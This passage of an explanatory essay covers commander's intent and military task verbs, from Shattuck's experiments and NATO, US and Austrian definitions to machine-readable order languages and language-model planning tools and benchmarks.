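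In 2025 the Canadian infantry officer Rolls used the 34% figure in *Commander's Intent Redux* to argue for dropping the separate intent paragraph. He would rely instead on clear purposes in the mission statements of the unit and the two levels above it, and would give every subordinate task a purpose as well. He notes that Canadian orders had no intent paragraph as late as 1991. His sample order is short, and an officer could use it to work up from task to purpose as in the bridge example. But Shattuck's results don't favour removing the paragraph, because the officers who matched the intent were the ones who referred to it, and Rolls's format would need its own test.

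### Later research on shared intent

Researchers can measure agreement without a panel of judges by having commander and subordinate rank the same list of possible actions. Winner, Freeman and colleagues (2007), in *A Metric for the Shared Interpretation of Commander's Intent*, used this method in a simulated law-enforcement task to compare intent statements that prescribed specific actions with statements of the values that should decide between actions. When the mission changed unexpectedly, the statements of values produced closer agreement. In the bridge example, "use the ford if the bridge fails" helps only if the ford is passable, while "arriving by noon matters more than arriving together" also helps the tank commander decide whether the four tanks already across should go on alone.

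Spearman's rank correlation is a common way to score such rankings:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of actions and d is the difference between the two ranks given to each action. Identical rankings score 1 and reversed ones −1. With five actions, a company commander who swaps the battalion commander's first and second choices scores 0.9, and one who swaps the first and last scores −0.6. The officer who scores 0.9 would still take the battalion commander's second choice, so a high score doesn't guarantee the right decision.

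Another method uses true or false statements. *Interpreting Commander's Intent* (Thomas, Pierce and colleagues, 2007) applied it to an exercise with soldiers from Singapore and the United States. The answers were scored with a measure called d′, which compares how often someone accepts true statements with how often they accept false ones. An officer who accepts eight of ten true statements and two of ten false ones scores about 1.7. One who agrees with everything scores zero, so the measure can distinguish understanding from polite agreement.

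The exercise was less suited to its main purpose, comparing basic communication software with a better version. About two thirds of the participants in the first run had experience of peacekeeping and similar operations, against 18% in the second, so any difference between the runs could reflect experience rather than software. The researchers also treated understanding the situation and understanding the intent as interchangeable. In Shattuck's study, some officers knew where the enemy was but ignored the larger aim, so the two need separate tests.

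Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani (2014), in *Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion*, tested whether training improves agreement. They designed a folding card that fits in a cargo pocket and helps a leader invent a scenario and ask "what if" questions about it. Subordinates have to explain their reasoning, because many commanders in earlier interviews had asked one question after another without discussing why an answer did or did not fit their intent. The study involved 166 soldiers in 49 teams, some of which were real units and others groups of captains put together for the day.

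The teams discussed a tactical and a social scenario for 45 to 75 minutes. Afterwards, their answers matched the leader's significantly better, and 70% of participants said they had learned something about the leader's intent. Average ratings for satisfaction and usefulness were about 3.7 out of 5. The researchers noticed that leaders varied a good deal in how well they ran the discussion.

The study had no control group, so the improvement might have come from any hour of conversation, especially among captains who had just met. It also did not test whether the agreement lasted or carried over to a field exercise. Still, the training takes only an hour, and the soldiers practised explaining decisions that no order had settled.

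### Backbriefs, rehearsals and Shattuck's drill

Besides the confirmation brief that follows the order, armies use a later check called a backbrief. Subordinates give it once they have made their own plans and can explain how they will carry out the task. A company commander might repeat "secure the bridge" perfectly in the confirmation brief, then reveal in the backbrief that the plan leaves nobody watching the ridge.

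In Chief Executive's *I Don't Know What I've Said*, Crissman, a retired American general, described how he prepared for an operation with Iraqi partners. He wanted several ways to confirm that his team shared an understanding, and he used them to find where the risk was greatest while he was still refining the plan. The commander may therefore learn as much from a backbrief as the subordinate does.

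Questions can also improve the intent itself. One brigade commander at the National Training Center had written a long intent statement, mostly a list of what each unit would do. When a battalion commander asked him to clarify the battalion's mission, he answered with some frustration that the brigade's main effort could not get through unless the battalion did its part right. That answer was probably a better guide for the battalion than the written statement.

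In a rehearsal, the leaders go through the operation together, often by walking over a large model of the ground. They can see whether two companies expect to use the same road, or whether the mortars will still be firing when a platoon arrives. A rehearsal is better than a backbrief at exposing problems between units, because the leaders of neighbouring units are present. But leaders who practise only the plan learn little about what each of them would do without it.

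Shattuck's company commanders had briefed their plans back before they saw the situation reports, yet most of their responses didn't match their battalion commanders' intent. Shattuck and Woods recommended using hypothetical situations to test whether subordinates understand the intent. In a backbrief for the bridge, the battalion commander could ask what the company will do if the bridge collapses after four tanks have crossed. The answer would show whether the company commander knows that another crossing is acceptable.

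Shattuck turned his experiment into a training method that a battalion can run with a video camera and a television. The commander and subordinates write their orders and brief them as usual. The executive officer, the battalion's second in command, then writes three to five situation reports in which the mission is impossible or already complete but the intent still applies. The commander explains on camera what he or she would expect each subordinate to do. The subordinates separately explain what they would do and why, and each then watches the recordings with the commander.

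The executive officer leads the discussion and has to consider the reasons behind the answers as well as whether they match. The recordings may show different ideas about doctrine, a reluctance to act on incomplete information, too much reliance on the written order, or too little thought for other units. Two company commanders might both say they would stay at the fallen bridge, one to protect the four tanks on the far side and the other because nobody has told him to leave. They would probably act differently in the next situation.

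Shattuck expected the method to improve units dramatically if they had a healthy command climate, but he had not compared units that used it with units that didn't. The four battalion commanders in his experiment found it worthwhile and said they had learned a great deal. Wildland fire crews also have to act on plans that their supervisors made before the wind changed, and in 2007 Colorado Firecamp, a training centre for wildland firefighters, republished the method with the materials for a safety drill.

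## Keeping one meaning across armies and editions

Some of the battalion and company commanders in Shattuck's experiment disagreed about what "delay" meant, although they served in the same units. Officers from different armies, or who trained ten years apart, may also disagree because they memorized different definitions. Armies try to prevent this by making one publication responsible for each term and by collecting the current wording in one place.

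### Who owns a definition

The US Army's *FM 1-02.1 Operational Terms* collects the approved terms from all Army doctrine. Each definition ends with the number of the publication responsible for it, called the proponent publication. "Ambush", for example, belongs to FM 3-90, the tactics manual with the 27 tactical mission tasks. If two manuals define a term differently, an officer can see which manual to follow.

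Labels before the definitions distinguish the different meanings. "(DOD)" marks a joint definition, which all the American services share, and "(NATO)" marks the alliance's. "(Army)" appears only where a joint definition also exists and differs from the Army's. For example, the joint definition of "all-source intelligence" can refer to a product or an organization, but the Army uses the term for the work of combining information from all relevant sources.

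The US Army updates an online version every month as new manuals come out, but readers need a military identity card to log in. For the latest joint terms, they have to consult a separate Department of Defense dictionary. A printed copy soon goes out of date and may also be internally inconsistent. In FM 1-02.1, the sample entry for "after action review" in the introduction includes a sentence on who takes part that is missing from the entry in the main list, though both cite the same manual. This discrepancy is harmless, but a similar one in the definition of "secure" could matter.

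According to *AAP-77*, NATO's terminology manual, many of the alliance's committees began compiling their own glossaries soon after 1949, without coordinating them. NATO did not adopt a policy requiring its documents to use "NATO Agreed" terms until 2000. A terminology office at NATO headquarters now manages these terms in English and French and publishes them in a database called NATOTerm.

National translations can lag behind the database. NATO (2019) still issued its general glossary, AAP-06, as a standalone publication that gave the date on which each entry became NATO Agreed. The Czech Ministry of Defence's download page, *Terminologický slovník AAP-06*, now offers an August 2024 English export of the "former" glossary and a Czech translation that reflects the database at the end of 2023, seven months earlier.

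The task verbs have their own agreement, STANAG 2287. A STANAG records that nations agree to use a publication, which contains the text. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Katalog chinnih standartiv NATO*, a catalogue of NATO standards in force with entries as late as April 2026, lists the second edition of STANAG 2287. This edition covers ATP-112, *Mission Task Verbs for Use in the Planning and Dissemination of Orders*. Both documents date from 17 November 2020.

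Nations can record reservations about parts of a shared NATO text, as France did in *AJP-3.2*, the alliance's doctrine for land operations. France objected to a sentence that treated air attacks on land targets only as support for land forces, and proposed a different one. In publications such as the UK Ministry of Defence's *AJP-01*, Britain leaves the NATO text unchanged but adds its own material in boxes marked with a flag, which takes precedence where terms differ. A British and a Belgian officer reading the same paragraph may therefore have to follow different definitions.

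### Four verbs in two wordings

Many American and NATO definitions are nearly identical. In both, for instance, to canalize is to restrict enemy movement to a narrow zone. The four verbs from the village example differ more. The NATO column below follows *Task Verbs* (Heger, 2013), a guide for Austrian soldiers. The guide predates the 2020 edition of the NATO list, so the current wording may differ.

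| Verb | U.S. Army, 2023 | NATO, as Austria adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| Seize | Take possession of an area by overwhelming force, so that the enemy can no longer place direct fire on it | Clear an area and control it, by removing all enemy forces and then preventing any enemy from using it |
| Secure | Prevent the enemy from damaging, destroying, overrunning or occupying a place, and protect it from direct and observed indirect fire | Gain possession of a place, with or without force, and arrange the unit so as to prevent its destruction or loss |
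| Clear | Eliminate all enemy forces in an area; also, completely remove an obstacle | Remove all enemy forces and eliminate organized resistance in an area, so that the enemy does not interfere with friendly forces |
| Contain | Stop, hold or surround an enemy force, so that it cannot withdraw any part for use elsewhere | Restrict an enemy force's freedom of maneuver to a specified area |

A company could end up in different places under the two definitions of "secure". Under the NATO wording, a unit that doesn't yet hold the bridge has to take it, by force if necessary. The American wording leaves this open. In one of Heger's examples, a platoon ordered to secure a crossroads first needs one group to support and another to assault, and then prepares defensive positions. But a NATO company has to possess the bridge, while an American company could secure it from the west bank if it could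 protect the bridge well enough from there.

They also differ on damage. If mortar shells knock a hole in the roadway, the American company has failed at part of its task, but under the NATO wording it has arguably succeeded, because the bridge is neither destroyed nor lost. A multinational battalion that wants to send tanks across should therefore state in the purpose that the bridge must be able to carry them.

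The NATO and American wordings of "seize" differ mainly in what a company must do after the attack. Under the NATO wording, it has to keep the enemy from using the area, so it can't simply take the bridge and move on to the crossroads. The American wording only requires it to take possession, and an order to hold the bridge would use another verb, such as "retain" or "secure". But the American company hasn't finished while a machine gun outside the objective can still hit the bridge. The NATO wording doesn't mention fire from outside.

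The American and NATO definitions of "clear" differ in which forces the task is meant to protect. Suppose an infantry company is clearing a village, and two enemy soldiers with a rocket launcher are hiding at the far end. They can't stop the company from completing its mission, but they could destroy a fuel truck an hour later. Both definitions refer to all enemy forces, but a commander in a hurry will probably look at the aim of the task instead. In the American definition, that aim is to stop the enemy from interfering with the unit's own mission, while NATO's covers friendly forces in general, including the truck.

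The American services don't fully agree with each other either. In the US Marine Corps Training Command's *Tactical Tasks*, clearing covers enemy forces "that could interfere with the unit's ability to accomplish its mission", so a Marine company could reasonably leave the two soldiers where they are. The Marines' list also has tasks not among the Army's 27, such as "rupture" and "protect".

The word "contain" may give the reader the wrong idea about the enemy. Heger explains that "contain" normally applies to an attacking enemy and is tied to specific terrain, while "fix" normally applies to a defending enemy. The thirty soldiers in the village are defending it, but an Austrian company commander ordered to contain them might expect an attack that nobody has mentioned. Or the commander might assume that the American staff meant "fix" and try to stop any part of the enemy force from moving,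 which is a harder task.

### How Austria changed its verbs

Austria is not a member of NATO, but it belongs to the alliance's Partnership for Peace and has agreed to use the NATO verbs in NATO operations and exercises. Its army decided to use them at home too, so that soldiers would not have to learn two vocabularies and remember which one applied.

Heger, an army major, was part of the working group that adapted the verbs. The group brought together staff from the army's language institute and its institute for higher command, and sent its results to the defence ministry in June 2012. It changed the Austrian terms to fit NATO's because it thought NATO was unlikely to adapt to Austria.

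For "secure" the group chose the German verb *gewinnen*. As an Austrian task verb, *gewinnen* had meant getting to a place, but it now also means protecting the place afterwards. One of Heger's examples is a platoon that secures a bridge so that a refugee convoy can cross. A sergeant who had learned the old meaning might lead the platoon to the bridge, report its arrival and wait for the next order, while one who had learned the new meaning would also post sentries and site weapons.

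"Cover" was one of the words that made a common list seem necessary. It could mean watching over other soldiers, ready to help them, or firing at a suspected enemy position to suppress it. In the NATO task, which differs from both, a covering force operates independently of the main force and protects it by intercepting, delaying and deceiving the enemy. A unit given the similar task "guard" stays within range of the main force's fire support.

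The guide itself sometimes mixes up these meanings. Under "guard", one German example uses the verb for guarding, but in the English translation the unit "covers" a brigade's flank. Elsewhere, a "covering sentry" watches over a soldier who is searching people, which is the everyday sense of "cover" that the list was supposed to replace. A reconnaissance unit that followed the English sentence instead of the German one could end up beyond the range of its own artillery. People who had worked on the list for months made this mistake, so a tired staff officer could make it too.

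The group also had to deal with a difference in grammar. NATO orders introduce the reason with "in order to" in both the mission and the intent. Austrian orders use *um zu*, "in order to", for the intent but *und*, "and", for the mission. In German, the platoon at the bridge therefore secures it "and ensures" the convoy's passage. A reader who didn't know this convention could mistake the second half for another task and start organizing the convoy.

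The guide marks ten entries as official NATO task verbs only until May 2012, the month before the group submitted its results. They include support by fire, follow and assume, follow and support, and interdict. Austria kept them as national task verbs, and all four are still on the U.S. Army's 2023 list. An Austrian platoon would therefore have understood an American order to "support by fire" after 2012, even though the verb was no longer on the NATO list meant to give the two armies common terms.

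Austria also added national verbs for jobs such as patrolling and guarding installations, because NATO put less emphasis on area security than the Austrian army did. It had to teach its soldiers the NATO verb "attack by fire", which was new to them because the attackers stop before reaching the objective.

### Words that keep a second sense

Fixing the meaning of a verb doesn't remove the word's other uses. Heger points out several:

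| Word | As a task verb | Other sense |
|---|---|---|
| Recover | Extract friendly soldiers or equipment from a place not under friendly control | A logistics term |
| Turn | Force the enemy from one direction of advance to another | A turning movement is a kind of envelopment that makes the enemy abandon its position |
| Seize | Clear an area and keep the enemy from using it | To grab a person, as in an arrest |
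| Occupy | Position a unit in an area without enemy opposition | To take over territory, as in an unlawful military occupation |

Heger thinks the context will show which meaning of "recover" an order intends, and it usually does. Nobody is likely to confuse arresting a rebel leader with seizing a bridge. But suppose the battalion orders the company to recover a damaged truck a few hundred metres east of the village. The job needs mechanics and towing equipment if the area is safe, but a platoon if the enemy is still there. The company commander can't tell from the verb whether the battalion knows if the area is safe. NATO recommends adding a qualifier to a term with several meanings, and two or three extra words would be enough here.

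Translation sometimes removes an ambiguity. The German for "clear" is *feindfrei machen*, "to make free of the enemy", and an officer who received that order at the mountain pass in California could hardly have thought it was about minefields. German also has separate verbs for destroying a force and destroying an object. But the English "reconnoitre" covers two Austrian tasks, *aufklären* and *erkunden*, so a translator has to choose between them from the context. English terms and spelling vary too, and Heger deliberately mixes "tank" with "armour" and American with British spelling because soldiers will meet all of them.

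Map symbols can also cause confusion. The symbol for "block" is shaped like a T. When it shows an obstacle's effect instead of a unit's task, drafters turn it around so that the leg faces the enemy. An infantry officer used to the task version could misread an engineer's map.

### When the edition changes

The U.S. Army's 2013 and 2023 lists of task verbs share 27 verbs and differ only in "defeat", which the 2013 list included among the effects on the enemy and the 2023 list omits. The word is still used elsewhere. The Marine Corps Association's article on terminology treats it as a tactical task. Under the NATO definition that Austria adopted, a defeated enemy can't take part in combat, or at least can't carry out its intention.

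Suppose the battalion's operations officer learned the 2013 list and orders the company to "defeat" the enemy platoon in the village. The company commander looks for the verb in the 2023 list and doesn't find it. The nearest match might be "destroy", which could mean fighting through forty houses, or "neutralize", which could take a few hours of mortar fire. But the commander at least knows something is wrong and can ask.

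Changing a term's definition while keeping the word is more dangerous, because readers get no warning. The sergeant who reads *gewinnen* in its old sense has no reason to look it up. NATO tells its drafters not to change a well-established term unnecessarily. This is sensible advice about wording and spares armies a good deal of relabelling, but it can also make a change of meaning harder to notice, because the familiar word is still there.

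New editions can take effect with very little notice. The planning doctrine that NATO issued on 17 June 2026 took effect on receipt, replacing the previous edition. If one headquarters received its copy a week before another, the two would have spent that week correctly planning from different editions.

Symbols and definitions also change at different times, because NATO keeps them in separate publications. Line of Sight's *NATO Mission Task Verb (MTV) Tokens* (2024), a Canadian Army page of map tokens, follows the 2011 edition of NATO's symbol standard. The tokens include interdict, follow and assume, and follow and support, three of the verbs that Heger lists as removed in 2012. The 2020 edition may have restored some of them, but users of the tokens probably won't check.

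Drafters can reduce these risks by naming the edition they are using alongside the maps and documents in the order's reference list. In an order for several armies, they can also briefly describe the intended result wherever the armies are known to define a verb differently, as with "secure" and "contain". In the confirmation brief, the commander can ask subordinates what would have to be true for the task to be complete.

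### Is a common list worth the trouble?

The usual argument for fixed verbs is that they save time. JM Publishing's *Fuse Pipeline*, a page from an Irish magazine, explains that commanders use them to give spoken orders more quickly, so all ranks have to understand each one. Among allies, a common list also reduces the work of comparing definitions. If thirty armies each kept their own definitions, they would have to compare 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 pairs to find all the differences. With a common list, each army compares only its own verbs with the list, which makes thirty comparisons in total. Austria therefore had to make only one comparison, though it may have to repeat the work for the next edition.

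The burden falls mostly on the people who have to learn the list. The Regimental Rogue's *Befuckled, and other Mission Task Verbs*, a page on a Canadian military history site, describes a staff college directory from about 2005 that took 93 pages to define 31 verbs. Its writer complains that officers at staff college struggle with wording that will satisfy the instructors, when they should be struggling with tactics. The page also collects joke definitions that students wrote in response.

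This is satire, and the writer doesn't show that a long list has ever harmed an operation. But the complaint fits the faults that Orlov and the Marine staff trainers described, in which officers used defined words without knowing the definitions. A precise definition helps only if everyone concerned has learned it, and small gaps in knowledge add up. Suppose a commander writes an order with three task verbs for two subordinates, and each of the three officers has a 90 percent chance of knowing any one definition. If these nine chances are independent, the chance that everyone understands every verb is 0.9⁹, or about 39 percent. If each officer has a 99 percent chance of knowing each definition, it is about 91 percent.

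Real officers probably make their mistakes on the same few difficult verbs, so 39 percent is too pessimistic. But the calculation suggests that an army gains more by teaching its existing list thoroughly than by adding a thirty-second verb. It also supports Austria's decision to use one vocabulary at home and abroad. The need to retrain sergeants who knew the old *gewinnen* would shrink as they retired, but with two parallel lists, every new recruit would have had to learn both.

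## Writing orders that machines can read

From about 2004, several armies tried to send orders straight from a headquarters to computer programs, mostly simulations for training and planning, and they expected to do the same with robots later. A lieutenant who isn't sure what "secure" means can ask at the confirmation brief, but a program can only do what its programmers prepared for that word. The armies therefore had to write down much of what officers normally leave to each other's training.

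### Why free text was not enough

When a staff trains with a simulation, it writes its orders on its usual command and control system, the software that shows the map, the units and the plan. Operators then read each order and enter it into the simulation by hand. A large exercise needs many operators, and they can misread orders.

Software could not simply take over this job, as de Reus, de Krom and colleagues explain in *BML-enabling national C2 systems for coupling to Simulation*. The Dutch army's system, ISIS, stored each operation order as a document in NATO's five-paragraph format, with a map overlay. The document contained all the information, but as free text that no program could extract automatically. The Norwegian system also stored plans as free text and map graphics, and it could not show which unit had which task or when.

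Battle Management Language (BML) was meant to replace the free text in orders with a formal language that both officers and software could read. Its designers wanted it to be unambiguous, yet expressive enough to preserve the commander's intent. They planned to take its meanings from existing doctrine, and to use it between headquarters as well as between a headquarters and a simulation or robot.

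### Verb frames

Different verbs need different information, but the five questions of a mission statement (who, what, where, when and why), which were the obvious starting point, are the same for every verb. An order to support must name whom or what to support, while an order to rest needs no such object. "Who" also has at least two answers, the one who gives the task and the one who carries it out.

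"Where" is also ambiguous. *Conceptual Requirements for Command and Control Languages* (Tolk, Blais and colleagues, 2009) points out that a location could be where the unit is or where its action happens. In the village example, a weapons squad on the west bank fires at houses on the east bank. If the order has room for only one location, a simulation may place the squad at the houses it is firing at.

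In 2006 Ulrich Schade and Michael Hieb proposed a grammar built around the verb, the Command and Control Lexical Grammar. Linguists call the parts that a verb demands or allows its frame. In everyday English, "sleep" needs only a sleeper, while "put" needs a person, a thing and a place. Schade and Hieb gave each task verb its own rule in the same way. The rules are all versions of one general pattern:

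`Verb Tasker Taskee (Affected|Action) Where Start-When (End-When) Why Label (Mod)*`

The tasker gives the order and the taskee carries it out. "Affected" is whoever the task is done to, such as the enemy in an attack, and "Action" is another unit's activity that the task helps or hinders. The label is a unique name that lets other orders refer to the task. Modifiers cover anything else, such as a formation or the instruction to move cautiously, and the asterisk allows any number of them. End-When is in brackets because most verbs don't require it.

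Some of the individual rules, as de Reus and colleagues list them, fill the pattern like this:

| Verb | What it acts on | Kind of place | End time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance | Nothing | A route | Optional |
| Ambush | Someone, normally an enemy | A location | Optional |
| Assist | Another unit's action | A location | Optional |
| Rest | Nothing | A location | Required |

The frames for "advance" and "block" show the difference most clearly. Written out, the rule for "advance" has no slot for an enemy, and its place must be a route:

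`advance Tasker Taskee Route-Where Start-When (End-When) Why Label (Mod)*`

A unit that blocks has to block somebody, at a particular spot, so the frame for "block" follows the pattern of "ambush":

`block Tasker Taskee Affected At-Where Start-When (End-When) Why Label (Mod)*`

The U.S. Army's list of tactical mission tasks works partly the same way, because it specifies what commanders should add when they assign certain verbs. The advantage of a frame is that software can enforce it. If the battalion orders the company to block the road but doesn't name the enemy, editing software can reject the order before anyone sends it. The software would still accept a "block" with no end time, although the Army wants commanders to give one in most cases. No frame can catch a badly chosen verb either, such as when the battalion should have ordered the company to secure the bridge instead.

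The designers of BML also disagreed about how powerful the grammar had to be. Programs can easily apply two types of grammar, regular and context-free. Tolk and others had argued that a regular grammar was adequate. De Reus and colleagues replied with the order "advance to area Alpha as soon as possible". A context-free rule can divide it into a task, a place and a time. A regular rule takes off one word at a time, first "advance", then "to", then "area", and the remainders have no useful name. The simulation needs "to area Alpha" as a single labelled piece because that piece becomes the destination in its movement routine. A regular grammar could probably accept most of the same sentences, so the disagreement is more about labelling the parts of an order for a program to act on than about which orders someone can write.

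### An order for a Dutch brigade

The standard example comes from an exercise in which a multinational division orders a Dutch brigade forward:

`advance MND-West M_BDE13(NL) along DUCK start at Phase1A label_3_11;`

| Part of the order | Slot | In plain English |
|---|---|---|
| advance | Verb | Move forward |
| MND-West | Tasker | Multinational Division West gives the order |
| M_BDE13(NL) | Taskee | The 13th Netherlands Mechanized Brigade carries it out |
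| along DUCK | Route-Where | Use the route that the plan calls Duck |
| start at Phase1A | Start-When | Begin when phase 1A begins |
| label_3_11 | Label | Other orders can refer to this task by this name |

Software then converts the line into XML, a text format that puts each piece of information between named tags. The brigade goes under "TaskeeWho", the verb under "What" and the route under "Where". The start time becomes a reference to phase 1A instead of a clock time, so if the phase is delayed by two hours, the brigade's departure is too.

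The order gives no reason for the advance. The rule for "advance" requires a Why, but de Reus and colleagues left it out to keep the example clear. The simulated brigade can drive down route Duck without it. But if the enemy has cut the route, a reader can't tell from the order whether the division wanted the brigade at the far end by morning or only out of another unit's way.

Schade and Hieb had acknowledged this gap in 2006. Their grammar had a slot for the purpose, but they had not yet worked out what could go in it, so their example order contained no purposes. They also acknowledged a problem with the verbs, which they took from the JC3IEDM, a data model that many nations use to exchange military information. Its list of tasks gave only a vague verbal description of each one. The grammar could therefore be used to check that an order to block was complete, but it did not define what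 a blocking unit does. A French and a Spanish programmer could read the same description and write different behaviour into their simulations.

The list also didn't match the vocabulary that officers learn. Advance, ambush, assist and rest are all verbs in the grammar, but none is among the U.S. Army's 27 tactical mission tasks.

### From experiment to standard

By 2007 the technology for sending orders from command systems to simulations worked. In May, an American project passed orders from ground, air and naval command systems to two linked copies of a simulation. Later that year, a NATO research group connected Dutch, Norwegian and American command systems to a French and a Spanish simulation, and demonstrated the result at a conference in Orlando.

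Only the American system could already produce BML. The Dutch and Norwegians added a German editor, in which the user builds an order from drop-down menus and picks units and places on a map. A person still had to restate the free-text order in the formal language, much as the operators had done, but now only once for all the simulations and with an editor to help with the grammar.

The Simulation Interoperability Standards Organization (SISO), an international body, began turning this work into a standard called Coalition Battle Management Language, or C-BML. Blais, Diallo and colleagues (2008), in *Coalition Battle Management Language (C-BML) Phase 1 Specification Development*, describe a plan in three phases:

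1. a data model, which lists the kinds of information an order can contain;
2. a grammar, which sets out how to combine them;
3. an ontology, a formal account of what the terms mean and how they relate.

For the first phase, the drafters went back to the five Ws as building blocks and made no rules for combining them into valid orders. They also stayed neutral between national doctrines. This was a practical way to get many nations to agree, but it left defining the verbs until last. Until then, the meaning of "seize" depended on its entry in the data model and on how each receiving program interpreted it.

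SISO published a C-BML standard in 2014 and its successor, C2SIM, in 2020. C2SIM also covers the starting situation, so a simulation can receive its units and their positions in the same format as its orders. According to *C2SIM in nutshell*, an introduction by the Dutch research organisation TNO, the aim is for each nation in a coalition to keep its own command system and simulation and still work with everyone else's. TNO describes the standard as specifying the "what" and not the "how". This refers to software rather than mission command, and means that the standard doesn't prescribe how messages travel or how each country builds its systems.

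*Lessons Learned Implementing the C2Sim Standard* describes how the U.S. Army's Redstone Test Center connected a draft of C2SIM to an American simulation for a multinational exercise in 2019. Soldiers could control simulated units from a real command device, which reduced the need for operators in between. But the behaviour they could order was very limited. The simulation needed many inputs that the message had no field for, so the engineers had to write fixed values into the code. If an order can't specify how fast a simulated platoon should move or when it should open fire, for example, a programmer has to set both before the exercise starts.

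### Whether a machine could use the purpose

Hieb and Schade (2007) soon returned to the missing Why and added rules to the grammar for expressing intent. They noted that there was no well-established way to model command intent, and that messages had to be unambiguous while still conveying a commander's goals. The 2007 NATO experiment did not use these rules because it only involved commanding simulated units, and the part of the grammar that assigns tasks was enough for that.

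This choice reflects how the simulations worked. Tolk and colleagues describe them as state machines, programs with a fixed set of conditions and fixed rules for moving between them. A purpose could be sent with the order and stored in the database, but it would have no effect unless someone had written a rule that used it. The sender could do little about this, because the language could not control how the receiving system carried out a task.

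Tolk and colleagues instead proposed sending a decision matrix, a table that gives the next task for each combination of current task and event. In one of their examples, an artillery unit is answering a call for fire when a second call comes in, and its next task is to check which call has priority. For the company at the bridge, the matrix might list "go to the ford" as the next task if the bridge collapses while the current task is "secure the bridge".

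A matrix is a reasonable substitute as long as somebody has thought of the event. A matrix of 12 tasks and 20 events has 240 cells, but none of them covers a ford that turns out to be too deep if nobody listed that event. The commander's intent exists for unlisted events, but the receiver has to be able to plan to use it. In 2009, Tolk and colleagues still had to allow for machines that couldn't plan. A human unit could work out the steps from a task verb, whereas a robot without planning ability might need the task broken down into steps for each vehicle.

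They also found that limits have to be stated more explicitly between machines than between people. An instruction such as "do not cross phase line alpha" has to be a separate task in the order, called a "negative task", or the receiving system won't handle it. Conditions that an officer understands easily have to be expressed in numbers. For example, "supplies are sufficient for the attack" has to become a quantity of fuel and ammunition, which depends on the terrain, the weather and the enemy.

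*The Operations Intent and Effects Model* (2013) later set out how intent, actions and effects relate, so that both people and software in a command system could share the commander's intent. This structure is sensible because a machine can detect that a task no longer serves its purpose only if it has a record of how the two are connected. But recording the connection is easier than acting on it. A convincing demonstration would be a simulated brigade that leaves route Duck without being told to, because following it would no longer achieve what the division wanted.

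The Australian paper *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) examines which principles of mission command could apply to machines. For commander's intent, its table gives the answer "Yes and No". The paper uses the Australian definition of intent, which covers purpose, method and end state. The U.S. Army removed method from its own definition in 1997. Method is probably the easiest of the three for a machine to follow, but the least useful once the plan has failed.

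### What language models do with orders

Large language models removed the original obstacle because they can read free text. *COA-GPT* (2024), which Goecks and Waytowich developed with U.S. Army Research Laboratory funding, gave a language model excerpts of military knowledge and a list of constraints in its prompt. The staff supplied the mission without having to fill in slots, the model proposed several courses of action, and the staff asked for changes in ordinary English until they had one they wanted.

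Goecks and Waytowich reported that this feedback aligned the plans closely with the commander's intentions. However, they judged the plans by the outcomes of simulated battles, not by whether the plans were doctrinally correct. A simulated force can win with an order that uses "seize" where it should use "secure". The feedback also makes it hard to know how much of each plan came from the stated intent and how much from the officer's corrections.

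Companies and military commands soon took up the idea. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) lists two American systems that generate courses of action, Defense Llama and Thunderforge. Defense Llama is a version of Meta's Llama 3 that the company Scale AI adapted for military users in November 2024. Thunderforge uses AI agents, and the Pacific and European commands began piloting it in 2025. Researchers have since compared models' work with what military experts write or require.

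#### Verbs in a generated order

In *Towards AI-Assisted Generation of Military Training Scenarios*, Hans, Ustun and colleagues (2025) worked with the Army's staff college to write part of a corps order for a fictional war in the Pacific. One AI agent directed several others, each with its own information, such as the units' purposes, the map or the planned responses to events. All of them used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The models confused directions when the map was described in words, so the researchers used a program to draw simplified maps instead.

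The system wrote the scheme of maneuver, and the researchers printed it beside the version by a human expert. They regarded the result as a success, and the text does read like an order. But the verbs differ in ways that would matter to the units:

| Unit | Human expert | Generated text |
|---|---|---|
| 25th Infantry Division | Destroys part of an enemy covering force, then seizes two objectives | Advances to positions "facilitating the seizure" of the two objectives; "friendly forces will decisively defeat" the enemy |
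| A British division | Attacks and seizes a third objective | Occupies attack positions, ready to reinforce |
| 81st Brigade | Covers an approach and protects the northern flank | "Will maintain its coverage" of the flank |
| Artillery and aviation | Neutralize the enemy in its defence zones | Disrupt the enemy and degrade its logistics |
| A Marine force | Takes over an approach when a boundary moves | Blocks three approaches, to prevent interference with the corps |

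The generated version gives no unit the task of seizing anything. A division commander who read it could move to the positions, report the task complete and wait for someone else to take the objectives. It also omits the third objective. It replaces "destroy" with "defeat", which is no longer on the Army's list, and "neutralize" with "disrupt", a lesser effect. It also replaces the expert's "cover", a defined task, with the vague phrase "maintain its coverage".

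The last row is better because it uses "block" as defined, for something a unit does to an approach, and gives a purpose. It lacks only the time or event that would end the task. Some of this wording may have come from the information the agents received, so its strengths and faults can't all be attributed to the model.

This is a single, unscored passage from an old model, so it illustrates a kind of mistake to look for but doesn't show how often current models make it. The mistake is natural for a system that has learned to write fluent English, because in ordinary prose "facilitating the seizure" is a wordier way to say "seizing".

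Newer tests have begun to cover doctrine directly. The question-writing instructions for *SALUTE* (2026), a benchmark for defence language models, include a category for explaining a doctrinal concept or the difference between two closely related ones, such as "secure" and "control". A model has to answer without seeing the source passage, so the test measures what it has memorized. Differences in definitions between editions and allies are therefore a problem here too. A model trained on manuals from 2013 and 2023 and on NATO's list may have learned several definitions of "secure" without being able to identify which one an order uses. Including the right definition in the prompt would avoid this, just as giving officers the definition does.

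#### Tasks and intent in a staff analysis

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of how models handle orders from higher headquarters. It covers mission analysis, the step in which a staff reads everything it has received and works out its tasks, limits and mission before anyone proposes a plan. Experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents, and 1,257 criteria, each describing either a requirement that a good analysis should meet or a mistake it should avoid. Twenty models each wrote at least three analyses per crisis, with a limit of 3,000 words.

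The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the items right. Claude Opus 5 got 56%, GPT-6 Astra 53% and the weakest model 38%. The results for some of the steps, pooled across the models in the main comparison, look like this:

| Step | Requirements met | Listed mistakes made |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints and restraints | 72% | 21% |
| Higher mission and intent | 66% | 22% |
| Restated mission | 55% | 25% |
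| Specified, implied and essential tasks | 42% | 22% |
| Information the commander needs | 31% | 15% |

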